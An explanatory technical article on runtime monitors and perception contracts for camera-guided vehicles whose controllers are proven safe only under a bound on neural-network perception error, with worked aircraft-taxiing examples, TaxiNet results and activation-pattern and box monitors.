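# Runtime monitors on neural perception in systems with verified controllers

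## A safety proof that depends on what the network reports

A runtime monitor on neural perception runs alongside a neural network while a vehicle is operating and raises an alarm when the network may have misread the scene. In cars that keep their lane, drones that land and aircraft that taxi by camera, a neural network (the *perception network*) turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the middle of the lane, and an ordinary controller uses those numbers to steer. Control theory has methods for proving that a controller will keep a vehicle out of danger, but the proofs hold only if the numbers are close enough to the true values. Nobody knows how to prove that a real camera and a large network will always meet that condition, so engineers add a monitor to check it, as well as they can, while the vehicle moves.

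The *state* of the vehicle is its true position, heading, speed and similar quantities. The *estimate* is what the perception network reports the state to be, and the *perception error* is the difference between the two. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle called the *closed loop*. A camera photographs the scene, the network turns the image into an estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the vehicle moves, which gives the camera a new scene. An error in one pass through the loop carries into the next, because a bad estimate moves the vehicle to the wrong place and the camera takes its next image from there.

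### An aircraft on a strip

Take an aircraft that has to stay on a strip reaching 8 m to either side of a centre line. Let x be its true offset from the line in metres, positive to the right. The network reports x + e, where e is the perception error. At each step the controller steers back by half of the reported offset, and wind or a rough surface adds a disturbance w of at most 2 m in either direction. The next offset is

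x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) + w,

which is the same as x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e + w. Suppose the aircraft is somewhere on the strip and the error is at most 4 m. Half the offset is then at most 4 m, half the error at most 2 m, and the disturbance at most 2 m. Since 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, the aircraft is still on the strip after the step. The same argument applies to the step after that, and to every later one.

An *invariant* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. The calculation shows that the strip is an invariant as long as the error stays within 4 m. This condition is the *perception assumption*, the condition on perception error under which the closed loop has been proved safe. With a perfect network the sum would be 4 + 2 = 6, leaving 2 m to spare, and an error of 4 m uses up all of it. The strip would not be invariant under any larger bound. If the error has a constant size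 E and pushes the same way as the disturbance, the offset approaches E + 4, which is beyond the edge when E exceeds 4.

Now suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and the network reports a position 6 m too far to the left at every step (e = −6) while the disturbance pushes 2 m to the right.

| Step | True offset | Estimate | Steering correction | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | −6 m | +3 m | 5 m |
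| 2 | 5 m | −1 m | +0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 3 | 7.5 m | 1.5 m | −0.75 m | 8.75 m |

When the aircraft is half a metre from the edge, the controller receives a reading of 1.5 m. The aircraft leaves the strip at the third step. At each step, the controller makes the right correction for the estimate it receives, and all three estimates are possible positions on the strip.

A violated assumption removes the proof of safety, but whether an accident follows depends on the vehicle's position and the direction of the error. With the same 6 m error and no disturbance, the aircraft settles 6 m to the right of the line, where the estimate is zero, and stays on the strip. If the error had the opposite sign, it would drive an aircraft on the right-hand side back towards the middle.

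### The rule behind the proof

The toy calculation never looked inside the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the general form of this reasoning, which computer scientists call assume-guarantee reasoning. Split the system in two. Call the controller and the vehicle's dynamics M₁, and the camera and the network M₂. Let P be the safety property and A an assumption about what M₂ delivers. In words: if the controller and vehicle are safe whenever A holds, and the camera and network do satisfy A, then the whole system is safe. In symbols, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P, and the rule reads

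⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption at all and ∥ for two parts running together. In the toy example P is "the offset stays within 8 m" and A is "the error stays within 4 m". The sum 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 establishes ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. Nothing so far establishes ⟨true, M₂, A⟩.

The rule is attractive because engineers can use established tools to analyse the part of the system they understand well. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that reasoning about safety requires only a bound on the perception error, not a model of the full map from scenes to estimates. Analyses commonly start from the easiest assumption, that perception is perfect. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, suppose a controller that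 keeps the vehicle inside an invariant set under perfect perception, and then ask how much of that guarantee can be kept with a real network, whose errors depend on fog, rain and light.

The value of such a proof outside the model depends entirely on A. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which holds of a mathematical model, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a physical system in its surroundings. The assumptions connect the two, and if they fail the guarantee "should not be trusted". The paper collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. These papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified and rarely state those about neural networks explicitly. A good part of the literature therefore has much the same gap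 as the toy example, with a proof about M₁ and an unexamined assumption about M₂.

### Why nobody proves the premise about the camera

Proving that the error stays within 4 m requires specifying which images belong to which offsets. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that the safety requirement of a lane-keeping car is fairly obvious, while a "lane" is hard to specify in terms of pixel intensities. The camera image also depends on more than the vehicle's position. Light, road surface, markings and other influences affect it, and engineers cannot fully list these or write them as equations, so Hsieh and colleagues think it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the map from states to images.

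The network itself is also hard to verify. Formal verification tools can handle only neural networks of modest size, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note in their paper on assumption generation that the results cover only part of the input space. Typically, such a tool proves that small changes to one given image do not substantially change the network's output, so the proof does not cover new images that differ more from the given one.

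Some researchers replace the camera with a learned model. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a generative network that produces runway images, and studies a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s down a runway at Grant County International Airport. The steering law resembles the toy one, with a steering angle of −0.74 times the estimated offset minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a learned model that maps each state to a single image, and applies it to a braking system in a driving simulator and to three small control exercises. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) bounds every observation that a learned stand-in for perception can produce from a set of states, then carries those bounds through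 the controller and the vehicle's motion. These are real closed-loop proofs, and they have become more capable over five years, but each applies to the loop with the stand-in inside it. They still depend on an unproved premise, in this case that the stand-in covers what a camera with a wet lens would deliver at dusk.

### A monitor in place of the missing premise

Checking ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ in advance is infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose monitoring the network's outputs against the assumption A during operation. The engineer then no longer has to show that the assumption holds for every possible image. Instead, the engineer argues that at each moment either the assumption holds, or the monitor raises an alarm and something else, such as a stop or a simpler controller, keeps the vehicle safe. This requires showing that the monitor catches violations and that the response to its alarms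 is safe.

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed detection* occurs when the assumption is violated and the monitor stays quiet, and a *false alarm* occurs when the monitor sounds although the assumption holds. In the toy example, staying quiet while the error is 6 m is a missed detection, and stopping the aircraft over an error of 3 m is a false alarm. The safety proof doesn't apply during a missed detection, whereas a false alarm only delays the aircraft. False alarms still have to be limited, because a monitor that sounds constantly has no missed detections but no airline would use it.

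Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, measure the two mistakes as the share of valid inputs that a monitor rejects and the share of invalid inputs that it accepts. They add that a network that outputs a quantity, such as a distance, is always slightly wrong, so someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. A safety proof can supply that threshold. For the toy aircraft it is 4 m, because the proof's arithmetic fails for larger errors. The threshold is cautious because it is the same across the whole strip, although an aircraft on the centre line can tolerate a larger error for one step than an aircraft at the edge.

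The monitor cannot simply subtract x from the estimate and sound the alarm when the difference exceeds 4 m, because the aircraft has no direct access to x, which is why it carries the network. Miao, Darir and Mitra note that the true state is also unavailable at run time in their method. In some vehicles, another sensor can substitute for a direct measurement of x. Otherwise the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, and the methods differ mainly in which signs they use.

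### TaxiNet

The best-studied real counterpart of the toy aircraft is TaxiNet, a perception network in an experimental taxiing system that Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the right wing and a handwritten controller that steers by the network's output. The network has 24 layers, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates two quantities. *Cross-track error* is the distance in metres between the aircraft and the centre line, and *heading error* is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. Despite their names, both are parts of the state. The perception error is the difference between the network's estimates and the true values.

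Boeing supplied two safety limits based on the dimensions of the taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, because beyond that it would leave the taxiway, and must point within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because it would be hard to recover from a larger angle. Boeing also set a stricter performance requirement, to track the line within 1.5 m. Engineers normalised the network's outputs to lie inside the safety limits, so the network will still estimate that an aircraft is on the taxiway after it has left.

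In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the network's estimates on 11,108 images from Boeing had a mean absolute error of 1.185 m for cross-track error and 7.86 degrees for heading error. Individual errors can be much larger than the mean, so a mean well below the 4 m bound does not rule out dangerous ones. When the study divides the taxiway into five lateral bands, the network puts 152 of the 398 images from the leftmost band in the centre one. This is the dangerous kind of mistake in the toy table, where a vehicle near the edge gets a reading near zero. The network rarely confused the two sides of the centre line, placing four images from the left on the right and four from the right on the left. It was also much less accurate in low light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*,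 sorted TaxiNet images by brightness and found that the network placed the heading in the correct class for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones.

Fremont and colleagues tested the whole loop in the X-Plane flight simulator, with over 4,000 taxiing runs of 30 seconds each that varied the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centerline, they required only that it come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they reran the failures with the controller receiving the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, none recurred. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, the fault lay with the camera and network rather than the controller and vehicle.

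The causes included dim early-morning light and a crossing runway that hid the markings. A less obvious cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moves through the picture on clear afternoons. Switching off shadows in the simulator eliminated the afternoon fluctuations. Retraining on more varied images cut departures from the runway to 0.6% in the best version, a large improvement but still far from a proof of safety. These results come from simulations of early versions of the network with deliberately awkward starts, so they don't predict an accident rate. They do show that the perception assumption can fail in ordinary weather, without an attacker or a broken part.

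### Four ways to support the assumption, and an objection

Activation-pattern monitors record which neurons switch on for the training images and raise an alarm when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes such a pattern as a sign that the network's decision is not supported by similar training data. Perception contracts set out which estimates the loop can tolerate for each true state, and their proponents then gather evidence that the network's estimates stay within those limits. Advocates of calibrated probabilities do not seek a guarantee that always holds, and instead estimate how often the network errs and how its errors affect the chance of an accident. They do so partly because, as Watson and colleagues argue, a contract cannot quantify safety once the network has violated it. The Simplex approach adds a simpler,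 trusted controller alongside the one that depends on the network and verifies the rule for switching between them, though Ferreira and colleagues warn that a simple controller without machine learning is often hard to design for camera-guided vehicles.

The objection to all of these is that somebody still has to show that the monitor, the contract, the probability or the switch is right about real images. This is the same specification problem that made the network unprovable. Proponents partly concede the point. Hsieh and colleagues, who helped found the contract approach, write that replacing the network with an abstraction means the verification problem "is now shifted" to proving that the abstraction fits the network. They offer statistical evidence for this instead of a proof.

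## The case for watching the network's activations

A perception network that sorts images into classes must by definition output one of its training classes, so it cannot answer "do not know" to a scene that fits none of them (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*). The network's confidence is a poor warning that an image is unfamiliar. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the network gave some digit a probability of 0.95 or higher.

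Supporters of activation-pattern monitors argue that if a network labels a scooter as a car while its neurons respond in a way they never did for the cars in the training set, the vehicle should not rely on that label. The monitor needs no correct labels during operation, because it only compares the network's activations with a stored record of its activations on the training images. Cheng and colleagues list other indirect ways to find perception errors, such as comparing the output with a second sensor, physical laws or earlier frames. These also work on perception software that uses no learning, whereas activation monitoring works only on neural networks.

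The comparison uses neurons because nobody can compactly describe a set of training images by its pixel values, as Cheng (2020) argues in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*. Neurons near the output represent higher-level features. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that late layers respond similarly to inputs of the same class and differently to inputs of different classes. The approach depends on this assumption, which may hold better for some networks than others.

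### The 2018 construction

Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Hirotoshi Yasuoka describe the original monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. They build it after training and leave the network unchanged. Most modern networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron counts as on (1) if its value is above zero and as off (0) otherwise, so the activation pattern of a layer with d neurons is a string of d ones and zeros.

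To build the monitor, a program runs every training image through the network once more. If the network's answer matches the label, the program adds the pattern of one late layer to the set Z⁰ for that class. It discards the patterns from wrong answers.

The program then enlarges each set. The *Hamming distance* between two patterns is the number of neurons in which they differ. The enlarged set Zᵞ contains every pattern within distance γ of a recorded one, and the program builds it one step at a time:

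Zᵞ = Zᵞ⁻¹ ∪ {p : p differs in exactly one neuron from some pattern in Zᵞ⁻¹}.

During operation, the network predicts a class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the watched layer's activation pattern is not in the enlarged set for that class.

This example works through the procedure by hand for a network that classifies an aircraft's position as left of the centre line, on it or right of it. The watched layer has four neurons, and γ is 1. The table lists four training images labelled "left".

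| Image | Values before ReLU | Pattern | Network's answer | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, −0.4, 0.7, −1.3 | 1010 | left | yes |
| B | 1.5, 0.3, 0.9, −0.2 | 1110 | left | yes |
| C | 0.8, −1.1, 1.6, −0.5 | 1010 | left | already in the set |
| D | −0.6, 0.9, −0.3, 1.2 | 0101 | centre | no |

So Z⁰ = {1010, 1110}. Flipping one neuron of 1010 gives 0010, 1110, 1000 and 1011, and flipping one of 1110 gives 0110, 1010, 1100 and 1111. Z¹ contains these patterns and the two originals, which makes eight distinct patterns out of a possible sixteen.

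As the aircraft taxis, the network outputs "left" for a new image with the values 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.8, which give the pattern 1100. No training image produced this pattern, but it differs from 1110 in only one neuron, so the monitor raises no alarm. For the next image, the network again outputs "left", with the values −0.5, 0.2, −0.9 and 1.4. The pattern is now 0101, which differs from 1110 in three neurons and from 1010 in all four, so the monitor raises an alarm.

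### Storing the patterns

A late layer with 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, and each recorded pattern has 820 neighbours within distance 2, so listing them all would be wasteful. The 2018 monitor instead uses a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart of yes/no tests on single neurons in which identical branches are merged. In the example, both recorded patterns have neurons 1 and 3 on and neuron 4 off, but neuron 2 is on in one and off in the other. The diagram for Z⁰ therefore tests only neurons 1, 3 and 4.

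Enlarging the set also takes little computation in this form. For each neuron in turn, the program removes the test on that neuron, so that the neuron may take either value, and then it takes the union of the results. In the example, Z¹ contains every pattern that passes at least two of the three tests. Z² contains every pattern that passes at least one, which is 14 of the 16 patterns. Z³ contains all 16, so a monitor with γ = 3 could never raise an alarm.

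A query takes at most one test per neuron, but the diagram can grow very large. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 variables, one per neuron, but it can be much lower. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Henzinger and colleagues built the diagram for a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory for a layer of 84. The size of a diagram depends on the order of the tests, and finding the best order is computationally hard.

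For larger layers, the 2018 construction watches only the neurons that most affect the class's output. The engineer finds them by computing the derivative of that output with respect to each neuron and keeping the neurons where its absolute value is large. If the watched layer feeds directly into a linear output layer, the derivative is the weight of the connection. The monitor allows any value for the other neurons, so it accepts more patterns and will not raise an alarm for an image that is unusual only in those neurons.

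Cheng and colleagues describe a later detector (Olber and colleagues, 2023) that replaces the diagram with an array in which each row is a stored pattern. A graphics processor compares a new pattern with every row at once and counts the differing bits. The detector needs no limit on the number of neurons, but its memory use grows with the number of stored patterns.

### Choosing γ

If γ is too small, the monitor raises too many alarms. The 2018 experiments included a network for German traffic signs that misclassified about 3.27% of the validation images. A monitor for its stop-sign class, watching a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer, raised an alarm on 32.92% of the images with γ = 0 and on 4.58% with γ = 3. On handwritten digits, with 40 watched neurons, the alarm rate fell from 7.66% at γ = 0 to 0.6% at γ = 2.

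The engineer chooses γ by raising it step by step on labelled images from outside the training set until an alarm is also a fair sign of a wrong answer. This step needs labels, though the monitor does not need them during operation, and the chosen γ suits real road conditions only as well as the validation images represent them. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka also suggest that developers watch the alarms after deployment, since frequent unfamiliar patterns would mean that conditions have changed and the network may need an update.

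### Boxes instead of on and off

An on/off pattern leaves out how strongly a neuron responds. An image with the values 9.0, −0.4, 0.9 and −0.5 has the pattern 1010, the same as image A, though no training image drove neuron 1 anywhere near 9. Henzinger and colleagues instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron. For the recorded images A, B and C, the ranges are 0.8 to 2.1, −1.1 to 0.3, 0.7 to 1.6 and −1.3 to −0.2. These ranges form a box in four dimensions, and the monitor raises an alarm when any value lies outside its range, as 9.0 does here.

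Boxes work with any activation function, while on/off patterns in their original form work only with ReLU. Boxes also take little memory, since each needs two numbers per neuron however many training images there are. For the digits, Henzinger and colleagues needed 8 seconds to build boxes on four layers and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. For a single layer, the decision diagram took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images. The box monitor added less than a millisecond per image, so speed is not an obstacle on a vehicle.

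The weakness of a box is that it can include regions with no training data. If half the images of a class have high values in neuron 1 and low values in neuron 2, and the other half have the reverse, a single box also accepts images that are high in both. On/off patterns can distinguish such combinations. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the problem by clustering each class's training values and drawing one box per cluster. They also tried balls, which were too coarse because neurons have very different ranges, and octagons, which add limits on pairs of neurons. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs than octagons on one layer, gave fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

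Engineers largely guessed how many clusters to use until *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) proposed a way to measure the empty space. The method divides the single large box into equal cells and counts the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the paper's example, five points in two dimensions give a grid of 25 cells. The boxes around two clusters touch four and three cells, so they cover 7/25, or 28%, of the large box. If the coverage barely changes as the number of clusters grows, adding more gains little. Engineers can also use the method to choose a different setting for each class and layer.

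Wu and colleagues also keep the wrong answers that the 2018 monitor discards. They build one group of boxes from correctly classified training images and another from images that the network wrongly put in the class. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in the first group, reports "uncertain" if it falls in both, and rejects everything else. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate right from wrong answers in the monitored layer. On the digits, they could usually eliminate uncertain verdicts by using smaller boxes. They warn that this may be an artefact, since a box shrunk around a single training image never overlaps another but is useless.

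Both kinds of box monitor give only yes-or-no verdicts. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many watched values fall outside the nearest box and use the count as a score, so the engineer can set the alarm threshold afterwards. They also extend boxes to convolutional layers, where one filter is applied at every position in the image. Tracking each position separately would make the monitor react whenever an object moved across the image, so they record three numbers per filter: its smallest value, its largest value and the fraction of positions where it is active.

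Yahiaoui and colleagues also compared watching only the last hidden layer with watching four convolutional layers as well. On small photographs sorted into 100 classes, the extra layers improved detection of images plainly different from the training data, raising the score from 83.5 to 89.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, the score fell from 79.6 to 76.2. They explain that earlier layers mostly reflect colours, edges and textures, which similar images share.

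### Allowing for small changes in advance

Cheng's 2020 paper starts from the problem that his monitor worked on standard image collections but produced too many false alarms on a laboratory race track. The light there changed slightly during the day, and the training images covered only some of these variations. He considers a false-alarm rate of around 1% unacceptable for automated driving.

His solution is to work out how small changes to each training image could affect the watched neurons. The engineer chooses a bound Δ on the change, either in the pixels or in the values of an earlier layer. Neural network verification methods then compute lower and upper limits for each watched neuron over all changes within Δ. A neuron is recorded as 1 if its whole range lies above zero, 0 if its whole range lies at or below zero, and "either" if its range crosses zero. A box monitor instead stretches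 its box to include the limits.

For image A, suppose the limits for neurons 1 to 4 are 1.6 to 2.6, −0.9 to 0.1, 0.2 to 1.2 and −1.8 to −0.8. Neurons 1 and 3 stay on, neuron 4 stays off, and neuron 2 can go either way, so the monitor stores 1010 and 1110. Enlarging the set by Hamming distance 1 instead would also have added 0010, 1000 and 1011, though no change within Δ can produce them. The computed limits can be wider than the true ones, so the monitor may still accept some patterns that no change within Δ can produce, but it cannot leave out any that such a change does produce.

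Cheng proves that an input within Δ of some training image never triggers an alarm. He also extends the record to two bits per neuron, which divide the neuron's values into four intervals. On/off patterns and boxes are both special cases of this scheme. However, Hamming distance loses its plain meaning, because a difference of one bit no longer corresponds to one feature being present or absent.

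Cheng tested the method on a network that turns camera images into waypoints for the vehicle to follow. The test is relevant to closed loops because the network outputs positions rather than classes, so the monitor keeps a single record for all the training images. The best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of inputs and the robust one on 0.125%, while both detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate. At ten frames a second, the robust monitor would average one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still too many for a vehicle that stops at each alarm. He calls the evaluation preliminary and adds that some monitors reached zero false alarms only because they hardly ever raised an alarm.

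### Comparing monitors, and monitoring object detectors

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) is a software tool that helps engineers choose among the many monitor designs and settings. It includes 19 monitors, 9 image collections and 15 networks. The user supplies a network and its usual data and can state a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool searches for settings that meet the goal, then tests the monitor separately on different kinds of unfamiliar input, including noise, changed contrast, inverted colours, rotation, and images from other collections.

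The separate tests matter because no monitor does well on all of them, which an average would hide. On a small network trained on digits, GradNorm was the best monitor at detecting noise, scoring 89 out of 100, but it scored 0 on inverted colours. Two other monitors scored 100 on inverted colours but only 62 and 66 on noise. The tool includes the box monitor but not the 2018 on/off monitor, and the comparison leaves out the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary. Azeem and colleagues therefore give a good reason to test any monitor on several kinds of input, but they do not rank the monitors described above.

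Object detectors are harder to monitor than classifiers because they must first find the objects in a scene. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka expected their method to carry over directly to detectors such as YOLO, which divides the image into a grid and proposes objects in each cell. Their own road test used a simpler network, which picks out the car ahead from a list of vehicles that another component has already found. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because there may be no detection to look up. *TRIM* (2026), which uses activation statistics to monitor 3D object detectors, describes the same problem with confidence scores, since a detector that misses an object may leave no candidate detection at all. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) also addresses detectors that miss safety-critical objects.

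*TRIM* also reviews earlier monitors of this type. For camera-based detectors, trimming, rescaling and converting activations to on/off values improved the detection of missed objects. For detectors that use laser scans, early layers were more informative than the final ones because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse data. This conflicts with the 2018 choice of a late layer, so engineers cannot assume that the preference for late layers in image classification carries over to other sensors.

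A monitor can instead check the network's detections rather than its activations. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Cheng et al., 2021) describes a monitor that divides the image into regions, records the locations and sizes of objects in the labelled data for each region, and raises an alarm when a detected object doesn't match the record. It also tracks objects from frame to frame, which can reveal when one suddenly disappears or changes label.

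### What an alarm guarantees

An alarm from the 2018 monitor means that the new pattern differs in more than γ of the watched neurons from every pattern recorded for the predicted class. This is certain as long as the software works as designed. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call it a "sure guarantee", unlike the results of statistical detectors, which hold only with some probability. Those probabilities come from test data, which Cheng and his colleagues expect to differ from what automated vehicles meet on the road, so they think their monitor would be easier to certify. Box monitors give a similar guarantee, since an alarm means that, for each of the class's boxes, at least one neuron is outside its range. With Cheng's robust monitor, an alarm also means that no training image lies within Δ of the new input.

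The certainty concerns the stored record, however, and an alarm does not by itself prove that the output is wrong. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class could enlarge them, an alarm always means that the input does not belong to the class the network named. To establish convergence, though, an engineer would have to know how the network responds to every possible image of the class. The paper's traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to come close to converging.

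The network's output can be wrong even when the monitor raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm means only that the pattern is in the recorded set or, for boxes, that the values are inside a box. Many different images share a pattern, and the pattern 1010 could come from an aircraft on the centre line that the network has wrongly placed on the left. The monitor is built without using the toy aircraft's 4 m bound, so a familiar pattern can accompany an error of 6 m and an unfamiliar one an error of 1 m. Experiments are needed to determine whether familiar patterns usually go with small errors.

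A silent monitor can support a narrower guarantee if the engineer adds a proof. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier method in which the engineer records the range of each neuron in one layer, then uses a verification tool to show that no combination of values within those ranges can make the remaining layers produce an output from a set declared unsafe. The tool analyses only the last part of the network, not the pixels, which makes the problem much smaller. This applies the assume-guarantee rule inside the network, with the ranges as the assumption that the monitor checks on every image. While the monitor is silent, the network cannot produce an output from the unsafe set. The network can still report an offset of 1.5 m for an aircraft 7.5 m from the line, because 1.5 m is an acceptable output for some other image.

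## The case for proving safety under a stated bound on perception error

An estimate that the aircraft is 1.5 m from the centre line is harmless when the true distance is 2 m, but at 7.5 m it can send the aircraft off the strip. A *perception contract* therefore gives each true state its own set of tolerable estimates. Its supporters prove that the loop is safe for those estimates and test on images whether the network stays within them.

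Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares proving safety under a stated error bound to driving with an imprecise speedometer. Drivers who know that the needle is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 mph below the limit. They don't need to know how the speedometer works, but the 5 mph bound has to be right.

Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign co-authored every contract study described below, so the evidence comes largely from one research group.

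### Conformance and correctness

Let N(x, c) be the estimate that the camera and network produce when the vehicle is in state x under conditions c, such as a certain light or fog. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M from each state x to a set M(x) of estimates that meets two conditions. For a loop with an invariant I, Miao and colleagues write them in roughly this form:

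- *Conformance*: for every state x in I and every condition c on the engineer's list, N(x, c) lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: for every state x in I and every estimate z in M(x), the next state is also in I.

Conformance and correctness are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, with M as the assumption. Conformance concerns the camera and the network, and correctness concerns the controller and the vehicle. Together they imply that a vehicle that starts in I stays in I.

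For the toy aircraft, if M(x) = [x − 4, x + 4], correctness follows from 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Conformance then means the network is never off by more than 4 m in any listed light or weather.

This contract is correct but smaller than it needs to be. If the network outputs z, the next offset is x − 0.5z + w, which stays within 8 m for every disturbance exactly when z is between 2x − 12 and 2x + 12. The largest correct contract is therefore M(x) = [2x − 12, 2x + 12].

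| True offset | Tolerable estimates | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −12 to 12 m | −12 to +12 m |
| 5 m | −2 to 22 m | −7 to +17 m |
| 7.5 m | 3 to 27 m | −4.5 to +19.5 m |
| 8 m | 4 to 28 m | −4 to +20 m |

In the earlier example, the error was −6 m at every step, so it exceeded the fixed 4 m bound from the start. Under the larger contract, the estimates at 0 m and 5 m are acceptable. The first violation comes at 7.5 m, the same step that takes the aircraft off the strip.

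In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) define a contract to allow any perception error, however large, after which the system still preserves its invariant. For a real vehicle, the largest such contract can be too complicated to write down, so they look for a simpler one inside it. Păsăreanu and colleagues, by contrast, compute the weakest sufficient assumption without analyzing the network.

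A useful contract can't be too large or too small. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but the loop isn't safe for all of those estimates. If M(x) contains only the true value, correctness is easy to prove, but no real network conforms.

### Lane keeping: let safety set the size

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. The car drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet marks the lane pixels in each image, and further code uses them to compute the car's distance d from the lane centre and its angle ψ to the lane. A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, then sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(0.45d / 2.8), up to a limit of about 35 degrees. Hsieh and colleagues build the contract in four steps.

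The proof starts from an invariant for perfect perception. It combines the car's distance d from the lane centre and its angle ψ to the lane direction into one tracking error, V = √(d² + ψ²), and requires that V never grows. A car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane direction then cannot reach the lane edge, 2 m from the centre.

Next they fit the centre of each set M(x) to data. They divide the starting region into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, they use linear regression on simulated images to predict the network's typical estimate from the true distance and angle. The resulting map is *piecewise affine*, meaning that each cell has its own linear formula plus a constant. The typical estimate often differs from the truth, and the bias varies from cell to cell.

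The third step sets the radius of M(x), which is a disc around the centre. An optimisation program searches the cell for the estimate closest to the centre that would make V grow. The radius is the distance to that estimate, minus an allowance for the program's numerical error. Bias shrinks the radius. Suppose the toy aircraft's network typically reports 80% of the true offset. At 8 m from the line it reports 6.4 m, and the smallest tolerable estimate is 4 m, so the radius for a cell that reaches the edge is 2.4 m, compared with 4 m without the bias.

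Finally, they check the program that would run on the car. They write M as C code that may return any estimate in the disc and connect it to the code for the controller and the vehicle model. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against a stated property, confirms that the invariant holds. This guards against differences between the mathematics and the software. For example, the formula for the steering angle contains a division that the C code has to handle differently to avoid dividing by zero.

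The contract is correct by construction, so only the network's conformance to it needs measuring. Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 simulated images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes at day and at dawn, and counted how many estimates fell inside the disc. In the finest grid, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. The share rose when they tested only on two-lane roads, because the network's estimates varied less there.

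The conformance score was close to zero near the lane centre, although a car there is in no danger. If the car is exactly centred, almost any error moves it slightly off the centre and V grows, so the disc allows almost no error. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced the rule "V never grows" with "V never exceeds 1.27", the low scores at the centre disappeared. Low scores remained for cars that were already off-centre and pointing further out, which are in real danger. A low score can therefore come from an unnecessarily strict invariant rather than a bad network, and engineers need to find out which before they retrain the network.

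### Learning a contract from counterexamples

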